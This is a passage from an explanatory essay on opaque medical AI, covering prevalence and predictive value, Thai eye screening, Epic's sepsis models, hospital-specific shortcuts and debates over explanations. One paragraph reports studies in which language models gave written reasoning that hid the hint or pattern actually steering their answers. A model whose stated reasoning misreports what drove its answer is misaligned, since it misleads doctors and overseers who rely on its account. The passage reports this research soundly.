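A model's positive results can become less reliable when fewer people are ill, even if the model is as good as ever at telling ill people from healthy ones. In a clinic where 100 of every 1,000 patients are ill, a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 90 of the ill patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones, so half of its positive results are right. If the same model is used for screening, where only 10 of every 1,000 people are ill, as in the earlier mammogram example, only 9 of its 108 positive results are right, or about 8%.

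If *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *p* the prevalence (the share of patients who are ill), the share of positive results that are right is

*PPV* = *sp* / [*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)]

PPV stands for positive predictive value. With *s* and *c* both at 90%, only the prevalence differs between the rows of this table.

| Patients who are ill | Positive results that are right | Negative results that are right |
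|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% | 98.8% |
| 1% | 8.3% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 99.99% |

The same arithmetic applies to blood tests and to models that anyone can read. A doctor who knows the local prevalence can correct for it without an explanation of the model. Sensitivity often changes as well, because people who come for screening tend to have milder disease than people referred by a doctor, and mild disease is harder to detect.

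### Eye screening in Thailand

Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Google had a program that detected diabetic retinopathy with more than 90% accuracy in the laboratory and could in principle give a result within ten minutes. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened when eleven Thai clinics used the program, based on observations of the nurses at work and interviews with them.

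The program's designers had set it to reject any image too poor to read safely. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, it rejected more than a fifth of the images, because nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong with their eyes. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* adds that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten people in the first two hours.

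The main problem in this case was that the program gave no result for many patients, though people often cite it as a collapse in accuracy outside the laboratory. When the program did read an image, it seems to have read it well. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested the program on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. Its sensitivity for sight-threatening retinopathy was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the same images, and its specificity was about the same as theirs.

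An earlier accuracy test could not have revealed the problem, because it left out the kind of ungradable images that later caused trouble. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) reports on 25,326 images from the Thai programme, all of them gradable. Google began working with nurses on new procedures, and Google Research says its programme has since provided more than a million screenings with partners in India, Thailand and Australia.

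### The Epic sepsis model

A widely used sepsis model failed more seriously, because it gave nearly everyone a score and the score was often wrong. Epic Systems, which makes the electronic records that many American hospitals use, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test on 38,455 hospital stays. Patients developed sepsis in 7% of the stays, and the AUC was 0.63. At a cut-off within the range Epic recommended, the model set off alerts in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were right. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUCs elsewhere ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

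The model failed partly because it used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the score could go up because the doctor had noticed the problem first. That would look like a successful prediction in the records, but it would not help anyone. The model was a form of logistic regression, so complexity cannot explain its failure, but it was proprietary, which made it harder for outsiders to examine.

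The model also behaved differently when the patients changed. When Covid-19 reached the United States, the model's daily alerts at 24 hospitals rose by 43% within weeks, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Covid-19, like sepsis, causes fever and fast breathing. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off because of the false alarms.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of adding up one weight per risk factor, which makes it harder to follow, and each hospital can adjust it using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, all of which had first adjusted it to their own records. For each system, the researchers found the cut-off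 score that would catch 60% of the patients with sepsis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that catches 60% of sepsis | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Healthy patients wrongly flagged | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

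("Healthy" here means without sepsis.) The new version beat the old one at every site, where the old one's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But a score of 30 would have set off an alert in Michigan and not at Emory, and Michigan would have missed more than 40% of its sepsis cases if it had used Emory's cut-off. Prevalence alone doesn't explain the last row, since MetroHealth had the fewest patients with sepsis, yet its alerts were right more often than Michigan's because the model wrongly flagged far fewer patients without sepsis. The figures leave out patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was ready. In Michigan, these made up 30% of sepsis cases.

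Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, show how much such figures depend on which patients are counted and how sepsis is defined. They trained the second version on about 250,000 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in early 2023. From March to August 2024 they ran it on 198,494 new visits without showing the scores to doctors. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three official definitions of sepsis they used. Under the definition used to train the model, the AUC was 0.89 for all patients but 0.75 for those admitted from the emergency department. The higher figure included 135,163 people who went home from the emergency department, and sepsis was presumably easy to rule out in most of them. A hospital with a busy emergency department could therefore report a better AUC than a neighbour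 using the same model.

Dutta and colleagues found no decline in performance over those months. This is somewhat reassuring, but the period was short and there was no new epidemic. Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations were using the second version of the model in August 2025, while more than 100 still used the first.

Local training improves the model, but it also weakens the comparison with drugs. A lithium tablet is the same in Michigan and Georgia, while the second sepsis model is deliberately different in each place. A trial at Emory would test Emory's version. It would give other hospitals some reason to expect the same procedure to produce a good model from their records, but they would have to check that it did.

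### A clue that exists in only one hospital

Image models can fail in a new hospital because they have learned something about the hospital that supplied their training images. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American institutions. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York and about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. The AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third institution in Indiana.

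The researchers found that a network could tell which hospital an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. This could help it predict pneumonia, because one hospital had much more of it than the other. A program that ranked X-rays only by hospital would have had an AUC of 0.861 on the two original sites. The network seemed to identify the hospital partly from a small metal marker that radiographers place in the corner of the image. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes a similar finding by Alex DeGrave and colleagues, who in 2021 examined models that detected Covid-19 on chest X-rays. Many of the models relied on text printed on the image, the edges of the picture or the position of the patient's shoulders.

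Blackman and Veerapen point out that developers can guard against this kind of overfitting without explanations, by holding back some of their data for testing. This works for patterns that are accidents of the training images, but not for the metal marker, because the held-back X-rays from the same hospital have the marker too. Developers would need to test on images from somewhere else to find that problem.

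### Do drug results carry over better?

Grote argues that London's comparison with drugs fails here. When a drug trial includes the relevant groups of patients, doctors often assume that the drug will work about as well outside the trial, whereas a model may do much worse at another hospital in the same city. The difference makes sense because kidneys clear lithium in much the same way in Bangkok and Boston, while a model's performance depends on local cameras, records and habits as well as on human biology.

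The contrast is easy to exaggerate, as Grote partly acknowledges by noting that philosophers dispute how far trial results carry over. A trial published in 1999 found that spironolactone reduced deaths among people with severe heart failure by 30%. Doctors in Ontario soon prescribed it much more often, including to patients who were older than those in the trial or had weaker kidneys. The drug makes the body retain potassium, and too much potassium can stop the heart. In 2004, David Juurlink and colleagues reported that hospital admissions for high potassium among older heart-failure patients had risen from 2.4 per 1,000 in 1994 to 11 per 1,000 in 2001, but found no significant fall in overall deaths. Cinà and colleagues argue more generally that drug trials often have unrepresentative patients, do not reflect ordinary practice and go out of date quickly.

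A hospital can also test whether a model works on its own patients without understanding how it works. It can run the model with the alerts off, as Dutta and colleagues did, compare the scores with doctors' later diagnoses, and choose its own cut-off. Once the alerts are on, it can watch for changes such as a jump in the share of patients flagged. Michigan's hospital noticed the Covid-19 problem from the alerts themselves. Doctors cannot test a drug on their own patients this way without giving it to them.

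Such testing needs enough ill patients, however. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs roughly

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138

patients who have the disease. Emory sees that many people with sepsis in less than a week. A breast clinic that screens 3,000 women a year, 1% of whom have cancer, would need more than four years, and it would also have to wait to learn which cancers the model had missed. Testing gets harder once doctors can see the alerts, because a patient who gets antibiotics early may never develop sepsis, and the alert then counts as a false alarm. Many hospitals don't do the testing at all. In a survey that Paige Nong and colleagues published in 2025, 61% of the American hospitals that used predictive models had checked their accuracy on their own patients.

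So drug results probably carry over better on average, but it is much easier to check whether a model's accuracy has carried over. The second half of premise 4 is true of a hospital that checks. A hospital that relies only on the maker's figures, as many did with the first sepsis model, has weaker evidence for the model than a psychiatrist has for lithium.

### Mechanism as a guide to new patients

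When doctors cannot test a treatment in a new group of patients, they can try to work out from its mechanism whether it will help that group. The philosopher Daniel Steel defends this approach in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), starting from a difficulty he calls the extrapolator's circle. To apply a result from one group to another, researchers need to know that the groups are alike in the ways that matter. But if they knew that much about the second group, they would hardly need the study of the first.

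Steel's solution is to trace the mechanism in the group that researchers have studied, then compare the two groups only at the stages where they are likely to differ. For example, aflatoxin, a poison from mould on nuts and grain, readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. The liver turns it into a compound that damages DNA in both animals, but mice have an enzyme that quickly disposes of the compound. Human livers are more like rats' livers at this stage, so rats are the better guide to what aflatoxin does to people. Researchers can learn this from liver tissue, without first measuring how many people the poison harms.

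Jeremy Howick, Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson argued in 2013 that this method has limits, because knowledge of mechanisms is usually incomplete, what happens in a laboratory may not happen in a patient, and mechanisms can behave paradoxically, as they did in the heart-drug trial. They also doubted that Steel's method fully escapes the circle, since researchers have to know something about the new group to decide which stages to compare. They concluded that mechanisms can sometimes help with extrapolation, but that doctors should be careful about relying on them. The spironolactone case supports both parts of this conclusion. Doctors knew that the drug raised potassium, so they could identify the patients at risk and the blood test they needed, but many patients came to harm anyway.

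Knowing how a model works could sometimes serve the same purpose. Anyone who knew that a network relied on a metal marker could predict trouble at a hospital with different markers before running the network there. A hospital that knew how heavily its sepsis model weighted fever could have expected false alarms as soon as it heard about Covid-19. Cinà and colleagues suggest using explanations in roughly this way, to discard implausible models before paying for a trial.

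The parallel is incomplete, though, because a drug's mechanism lies partly in the patient's body, which differs between patients. A model's calculation is the same wherever it runs, but the way diseases, cameras and doctors' habits produce its input data varies, and explaining the calculation doesn't cover that. Beede and colleagues learned how dark the Thai clinics were by visiting them, and nobody could have learned this from Google's network.

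Even a complete list of the variables a model uses may be hard to judge because, as Grote notes, medical knowledge is often too patchy to show whether a variable causes the disease or is linked to it by coincidence. On Grote's view, transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work elsewhere, since developers could instead train it on larger and more varied data. Medical data are often too scarce for that to be enough, however. Blackman and Veerapen add that a model with a sensible explanation can still be wrong. The comparison of Epic's two models supports this, since the more complex one did better at all four sites.

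A model also avoids the extrapolator's circle more easily than a drug, because researchers can run it on the next hospital's stored records without risk to anyone. This shows whether the model is accurate there, but not whether patients will benefit. Knowing how the model works is therefore most useful when stored records cannot help, either because the hospital has too few cases of the disease or because the change that will make the model less accurate has not happened yet.

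## What an explanation would add

A hospital that has checked an opaque model on its own patients still has to decide whether to require an explanation too. Under premise 5 it should not, because requiring one reduces accuracy and adds nothing that makes up for the loss. Engineers can measure the lost accuracy, but it is harder to establish what an explanation adds, because that depends on what doctors do with it and on whether patients are owed anything besides a correct result.

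### The price in accuracy

London's charge of "lethal prejudice" applies to people who would choose a less accurate model because it is simpler. It doesn't apply when the simpler model is equally accurate, which Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues is often the case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She calls the general trade-off between accuracy and simplicity a myth. When the data form a table with meaningful columns, such as age or blood pressure, simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well once the data are carefully prepared.

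Rudin helped to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid from records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed data set, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. But because the team could understand its models, it found errors in the records and false assumptions about how they were produced, and correcting these improved the predictions considerably. In the end, the most accurate models were small and used meaningful variables. Most comparisons of algorithms use one fixed data set, so they don't measure this benefit.

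Medical comparisons support Rudin for tabular data. In 2019 Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies comparing logistic regression with machine learning for predicting a diagnosis or an outcome. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in AUC was zero. Machine learning did better only in the comparisons that were open to bias, for example because researchers had tested a model on the data they built it from. However, most of the studies used fairly few variables, which limits how much a complicated method can improve on a simple one.

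Interpretable models can be less accurate on images, and one of the best measurements of the loss comes from Rudin's own group. Mirai, a neural network from Barzilay's team at MIT, uses a mammogram to estimate a woman's risk of developing breast cancer over the next few years. In 2024, Jon Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues reported on a simplified version that keeps Mirai's first layers and replaces the rest with a measure of how much the two breasts differ at the place where they differ most. On about 210,000 mammograms, the simplified version had an AUC of 0.79 for cancer within a year, compared with 0.84 for Mirai. In 100 pairs of women, each with one who developed cancer and one who didn't, it would rank about five more pairs the wrong way round. The results suggest that much of what Mirai detects is probably asymmetry, but the simplified version's first layers are still opaque.

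Epic's second sepsis model was harder to follow than the first and did better everywhere, which again suggests that interpretability reduces accuracy. But each hospital had also adjusted the model to local records, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from complexity. In the Oxford thesis *Black-box AI in Medicine*, Mishra expects opaque models to pull ahead in future. People who build an interpretable model rely on their understanding of the illness to choose its form, and Mishra doubts that this understanding will grow as fast as data and computing power. The prediction seems likely to hold for scans but is less convincing for a table of twenty blood results, where the main limit on accuracy may be the information missing from the table.

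Rudin and London disagree less than their slogans suggest. According to Hatherley and colleagues, Rudin would allow a black box in high-stakes decisions only after someone has shown that no interpretable model can match its accuracy. This rule would let a hospital use Mirai, at least until someone builds an interpretable model that is as accurate, and London has no objection to a simple model that is just as good. They differ over who has to look for one. If a company may sell an opaque model as soon as it passes its tests, the company has little reason to search for an interpretable equivalent and sometimes has a reason not to. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 items of information, but a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts about as well, and no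 company could charge much for that.

The first half of premise 5 is therefore false as a general claim, though it holds for some tasks, including important ones. For those tasks, a hospital has to ask what it would gain by giving up accuracy.

### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

What an explanation would add depends on whether the doctor can read the model's own calculation or gets only a post hoc explanation of it. Some post hoc methods produce heat maps, while others divide the prediction among the variables. If the average patient's risk is 10% and this patient's is 25%, a method of the second kind might attribute nine of the extra fifteen percentage points to blood sugar, four to weight and two to age.

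Reading the calculation helps a doctor in a practical way that no test result can. Doctors often know something that is not in the record, and have to decide how far it should change the estimate. Rudin points out that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and that many judges may not realise this. Similarly, a doctor worried by a patient's confusion can see from a points chart whether confusion has already been counted. The doctor who used the opaque sepsis program in the earlier example could not check this, and might count the confusion twice or leave it out.

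Post hoc explanations don't reliably offer this. Rudin argues that they must be wrong somewhere, since an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the doctor doesn't know when. Even an explanation that matches every output can misdescribe how the model works. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores, found that race was one of its terms, and accused the program of depending on race. Rudin thinks the program may have used only age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the data.

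Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that an explanation can be useful without exactly copying the model. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and human experts' explanations are inexact too. The three researchers cite an experiment in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when the input changed. This fairly answers the claim that such explanations are worthless because they simplify, since every summary leaves something out. It doesn't answer the ProPublica example, where the summary added something that wasn't in the original model.

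A heat map shows which parts of an image counted towards a network's answer, but not how the network used them. Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a husky, for which the map for "husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers and drew the maps again. With some popular methods the maps barely changed and still traced the outline of the object, although the networks could no longer recognise anything. Other methods passed the test, so a hospital would need to know which method it had bought.

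In a 2021 article, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam called explainable AI in health care a "false hope". If a map highlights part of a lung, the radiologist has to guess whether the network responded to a cloudy patch, the edge of the heart or some texture nobody would think of, and will tend to assume that it responded to what a radiologist would notice. They thought that explanations could still help developers and auditors, who look at a model's behaviour over many cases, but could not reassure a doctor about one patient. Boris Babic and colleagues, who called for trials of high-risk systems in a 2021 *Science* article, added that the opaque model still makes the decisions, whatever the explanation looks like. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* quotes their distinction between this arrangement, which they said gives "ersatz" understanding, and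 a model that is transparent in itself.

Cinà and colleagues accept the objection for images but not for health records, because a pixel has no meaning of its own and a high blood sugar does. If an explanation shows that a program treated a laboratory result as harmless and the doctor finds that result alarming, the doctor has a specific reason to distrust the output. They also compare explanations with *p*-values, the standard measure of statistical significance, which many researchers misuse without anyone proposing to abolish significance tests. The comparison is less reassuring because training has not ended the misuse of *p*-values.

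### Do clinicians catch more errors?

Experiments can test whether explanations help people notice a model's mistakes. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran the most informative one, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, between April 2022 and January 2023 with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in thirteen American states. Participants were asked to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused acute respiratory failure in nine real patients, using descriptions that included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They diagnosed the first two cases without AI, with a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. For the next six they also saw a program's estimates, and for the last they received advice from an imaginary colleague.

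Three of the six cases with AI used an ordinary model. The other three used one that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to rate pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see heat maps as well and 231 to see none. The table gives the change in accuracy from the baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

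| | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Heat maps recovered 2.3 of the points that clinicians lost to the biased model, but the interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the trial doesn't show that they helped. The extra 1.5 points with the ordinary model could also be due to chance. The maps showed the bias plainly. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that highlighted the patient's bones, whose density reveals age, and not the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, which the patient did not have. The Hospitalist reports that most of the harm came from clinicians accepting wrong diagnoses like this one, and that Sarah Jabbour had expected them to notice.

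Taken at face value, the figures imply that AI without heat maps stops helping once about a fifth of its outputs come from the biased model, since 2.9 × 0.8 is roughly 11.3 × 0.2. With heat maps the limit is about a third. The trial was too small to show that these limits differ. It was also a web survey of fairly young clinicians who could not examine the patient, and nobody had told them to look for a fault. Ghassemi and colleagues had a different use in mind, auditing a model across many cases. An auditor who went through several hundred of the biased model's maps in one sitting would presumably have noticed the highlighted bones. Caruana's team likewise found the asthma pattern by reading a whole model without time pressure, long before any clinical use.

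Later evidence is similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, rated only eight of 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with a program's prediction, and then with a heat map added. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. Another of the eight compared three kinds of explanation in 118 people. An altered version of the image that would have changed the program's answer scored highest for understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not clinicians, and greater trust would not have helped the people who saw Jabbour's biased model.

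Some studies do report gains from explanations. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), participants who saw explanations did better, but the study included only cases in which the program's advice was right, so anything that made people follow the advice more often would have raised their scores. A 2024 experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues, which Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring emphasize, provides better evidence. Radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the program's output alone. They were also more likely to follow the program when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

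An explanation needs to help the doctor tell the program's wrong answers from its right ones, which is hard when the program is good. Suppose a program gives yes-or-no answers and is right in 90 of 100 cases. A doctor who always agrees with it is also right 90 times. If an explanation leads the doctor to reject five of the ten wrong answers but also five of the 90 right ones, the doctor is still right only 90 times. An explanation that catches half of the errors therefore improves the doctor's accuracy only if it leads the doctor to reject fewer than one in eighteen right answers. That limit is even lower for a more accurate program.

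The same point limits the case that Hatherley and colleagues made in 2022 for interpretable models, that doctors who understand a system are more likely to act on it. They quote the psychologist Michael Yeomans and colleagues, who concluded from experiments on recommending jokes that algorithms need to be understood as well as accurate. If doctors behave the same way, a readable model raises *u*, the share of alerts they act on, in the earlier formula for harms averted. This benefits patients when the model is sound and harms them when it is faulty. The clinicians in Jabbour's study were already too willing to follow a bad model. Greater use is therefore a good reason to prefer a readable model only where doctors ignore sound advice, as they often do with alerts.

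### Explanations in sentences

Large language models can write out reasons for a diagnosis, which is closer to what a colleague would offer than a heat map on an X-ray is. In 2025 Philipp Spitzer and colleagues reported an experiment in which 101 radiologists diagnosed cases with or without a language model's help. Those who saw its step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and also more accurate than those who saw only its answer. That is a much larger effect than any heat map has had. Written reasons mention particular features of the image or the history, which a radiologist can check for.

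Written advice can also mislead doctors. In a 2025 study, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI. The doctors could consult a language model's advice when making their diagnoses. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those whose advice had no planted errors.

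A model's written reasoning is not a record of how it reached its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions in which the right option was always "A". The models then tended to choose "A" on new questions, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. In a 2025 test, researchers at the AI company Anthropic slipped hints into questions and looked at the cases where the hint had changed the answer. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases for Anthropic's own model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in 39% for DeepSeek R1. As with a colleague's stated reasons, a doctor can still check the model's claims against the patient, but they are not evidence that nothing else influenced the answer, such as a referral note suggesting the diagnosis.

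### Consent

Some reasons for wanting an explanation would remain even if it never prevented an error. One is that patients need enough information to consent to their treatment. In the literature that Blackman and Veerapen reviewed, opponents of requiring explanations answer that consent has always been about risks and benefits rather than how a treatment works, and that the leaflet in a packet of tablets lists side effects without explaining why the tablets work. Supporters say that patients cannot weigh a recommendation unless they know which facts about them it was based on.

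Opponents of requiring an explanation seem to be right about the woman whose mammogram a classifier has flagged. The classifier's error rates give her chance of having cancer. Beyond that, she needs to know what a biopsy involves, what might happen if she waits, and perhaps that a program took part. It would be kind to tell her what the radiologist can see on the image too, but that would describe her breast, not explain the classifier.

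A program that recommends a treatment also raises the question of whether its goal matches the patient's values, which Mishra calls value congruence. In Bjerring and Busch's example, the network may have ranked surgery above the treatment Mary preferred because its makers built it to maximise ten-year survival. If she would accept a slightly higher risk to avoid the operation, her doctor should tell her what the program maximises, since its ranking doesn't reflect her priorities. This doesn't require an explanation of the program's output in her case. The makers can state once, for everybody, what it maximises, and her doctor can then ask for the estimated survival under each option and let her rank them.

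The public may care less about explanations than ethicists do. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of two British citizens' juries, whose members were less inclined to put explanation above accuracy in health care than in other settings. But jurors thinking about patients in general are not in the position of someone who has just had bad news, and Berman Chan argues that being able to explain a diagnosis helps patients accept it. When it does, the patient needs an explanation of the illness, which a scan or biopsy result can often supply.

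### Contesting a decision

A patient who thinks a decision is wrong is in a different position from one who is deciding whether to consent. Suppose a program rates a patient's risk as too low for a place on a kidney clinic's list. Telling the patient that the program is right 92% of the time does not answer the complaint, which is that this case is one of the other 8%. The patient's record may contain a wrong entry, or the program may not allow for something unusual about the patient.

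Wrong entries are common when a model takes many inputs. Rudin notes that if clerks make a mistake in 1% of the items that go into a COMPAS score, more than half of all scores will contain at least one error. With 130 items, the share is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. Most of these errors will not change the result, but a defendant or patient can find the ones that do only by seeing the entries and learning which of them affect it.

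To contest a decision, a patient needs some information about that particular output, but less than a full explanation. The clinic can show the patient the entries the program used, then run it again with one of them changed. If correcting a creatinine result from 90 to 190 changes the program's decision, that is a fact about its behaviour, not an approximation of it, so Rudin's objection to post hoc explanations doesn't apply. The driver in Zerilli and colleagues' example received the same kind of reason. However, somebody has to think of the right entry to change, and with hundreds of interacting entries, the search may miss it. The patient also needs a person with the authority to overrule the program. Blackman and Veerapen observe that critics of opaque AI often assume there is no such person, which is an objection to automatic decisions more than to opaque ones.

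### Scarce treatments

The case for explanation is strongest when patients compete for scarce resources. In *“Just” accuracy?*, Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) accept that accuracy matters for the results of rationing, because a liver given to someone who was bound to die of another cause could have saved somebody else. But they argue against London that a fair result is not enough, and that patients who lose out are also entitled to a fair procedure, with open criteria, protection from bias and someone to hold to account. They think a procedure that nobody can explain cannot offer these.

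The ranking of American liver patients shows how a readable formula can help doctors correct unfairness. Since 2002 the national system has ranked most adults waiting for a liver by a formula based on blood tests, including creatinine, which rises when the kidneys are failing. Creatinine comes from muscle, and women on average have less muscle, so the formula underestimated how ill many women were, and women were more likely than men to die waiting. Statistics on deaths revealed the unfairness, and they would have done so for an opaque model too. But because the formula was public, doctors could work out the cause, debate the remedy and change one term. Since 2023 a revised formula has added a little over one point for women.

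In Britain the problem was what the formula was meant to estimate. The liver allocation scheme introduced in 2018 scores each patient by how much longer they are likely to live with a transplant than without one, counting only the first five years. Critics pointed out that a 25-year-old who might gain forty years gets no more credit than a 65-year-old who might gain six. Measuring the formula's accuracy would not have revealed this, because it may predict five-year survival perfectly well. People needed to know what the scheme was counting, which, again, its designers can state once for everybody.

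Neither example shows that every output needs an explanation, but rationing would be harder to defend with an opaque model than with these formulas. The model might predict survival from a patient's postcode, since poor people tend to die sooner, and most people would think it wrong to give them fewer livers for that reason. Deleting the postcode may not help, because other inputs can stand in for it. A hospital can check whether poorer patients do worse under the model, but if they do, it cannot tell how much of the difference comes from their illness and how much from factors that should not count. One compromise is to let an opaque model estimate survival and feed that estimate into a public rule, so that only the estimate is opaque.

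In *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) consider decisions to stop life-sustaining treatment because it has almost no chance of working. Families often distrust these decisions, partly because doctors sometimes call a treatment futile when the real reason is its cost. Prince and colleagues think opaque AI may be poorly suited to such disputes, but they don't rule it out. A more accurate forecast could spare some patients pointless suffering and save others whose treatment would have been stopped too soon, and they think these benefits may outweigh the loss of transparency.

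They also describe how acting on a program's forecasts can undermine the evidence of its accuracy. Suppose a program marks 100 patients as hopeless, and ten of them would have lived with further treatment. If doctors stop treating all 100, all 100 die, and the program appears to have been right every time. Retraining it on those records would make it more confident. An explanation might reveal that the program had marked patients as hopeless for a bad reason, but a more reliable remedy is evidence from patients whose doctors continued treatment despite a poor forecast. Premise 4 fails in this situation unless someone collects that evidence.

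### Answering for the decision

Doctors must also be able to justify what they do, and some writers think that a doctor who acts on an unexplained output has given up part of this duty. Mishra argues that accountability, in a sense that includes responsibility for a decision, good conduct and compensation for harm, does not require explanations. The doctor must first justify relying on the program for this patient. The doctor could reasonably answer that a trial supported the program for this purpose and included patients like this one, that the hospital had checked the program locally, and that nothing in the examination contradicted the output. Doctors give the same kind of answer when they rely on a laboratory result.

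Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring borrow the term *institutional explanation* for this kind of information, which includes who built a system, what they did to avoid bias and which cases it is known to get wrong. They think post hoc explanations are more useful when combined with it. It is less obvious that post hoc explanations make institutional ones more useful, since a doctor who has the institutional facts gains little from a heat map that may have nothing to do with the output.

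An explanation of a single output matters more after something has gone wrong. The hospital then needs to know whether other patients are at risk, and it cannot learn from an error rate whether the failure came from a new scanner, a software update or bad luck. Investigators can often find out by rerunning the program on altered inputs, as Zech's team did with X-rays from different hospitals. This takes days and a technical team, so it is practical for an inquiry but not for a doctor on a night shift.

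### Trust in a reliable process

Most of these answers rely on facts about testing, limits and error rates instead of an explanation of the output. The philosopher Juan Durán and the bioethicist Karin Jongsma gave this approach a theory, *computational reliabilism*, in a 2021 article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. The theory builds on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People trust their eyesight on this basis without knowing how the retina works. According to computational reliabilism, someone is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, whether or not anyone can follow it.

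Durán and Nico Formanek had earlier set out four kinds of evidence for reliability. Developers can verify that the software does what they designed it to do and validate its results against the world. They can test whether the results hold under small changes in the inputs and assumptions. They can look at the record of similar methods, including the failures. They can also draw on experts who know the subject. Durán and Jongsma also argue that post hoc explanation only moves the problem, because the explaining program is another algorithm that a doctor needs a reason to trust.

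The theory has a limit, which its authors state. A reliable output gives a doctor good reason to believe something, for instance that a treatment would probably shrink a tumour. Whether to give the treatment also depends on professional judgement and on what the patient wants. This fits what the cases of consent and rationing suggest. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, who defend explanations, agree that information about reliability can help doctors justify accepting or overriding an output.

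The main objection is the generality problem, an old objection to reliabilism in general. The process behind any output can be described more or less broadly, and its reliability may depend on the description. Suppose a classifier reads mammograms from 1,000 women and is right for 950 of them. Fifty of the women have breast implants, and it is right for 30 of those. For a woman with implants, the process is 95% reliable if we describe it as "this classifier reading a mammogram" and 60% reliable if we describe it as "this classifier reading a mammogram with implants". Under computational reliabilism, her doctor should trust a reliable process, but the theory has no rule for choosing which description to use.

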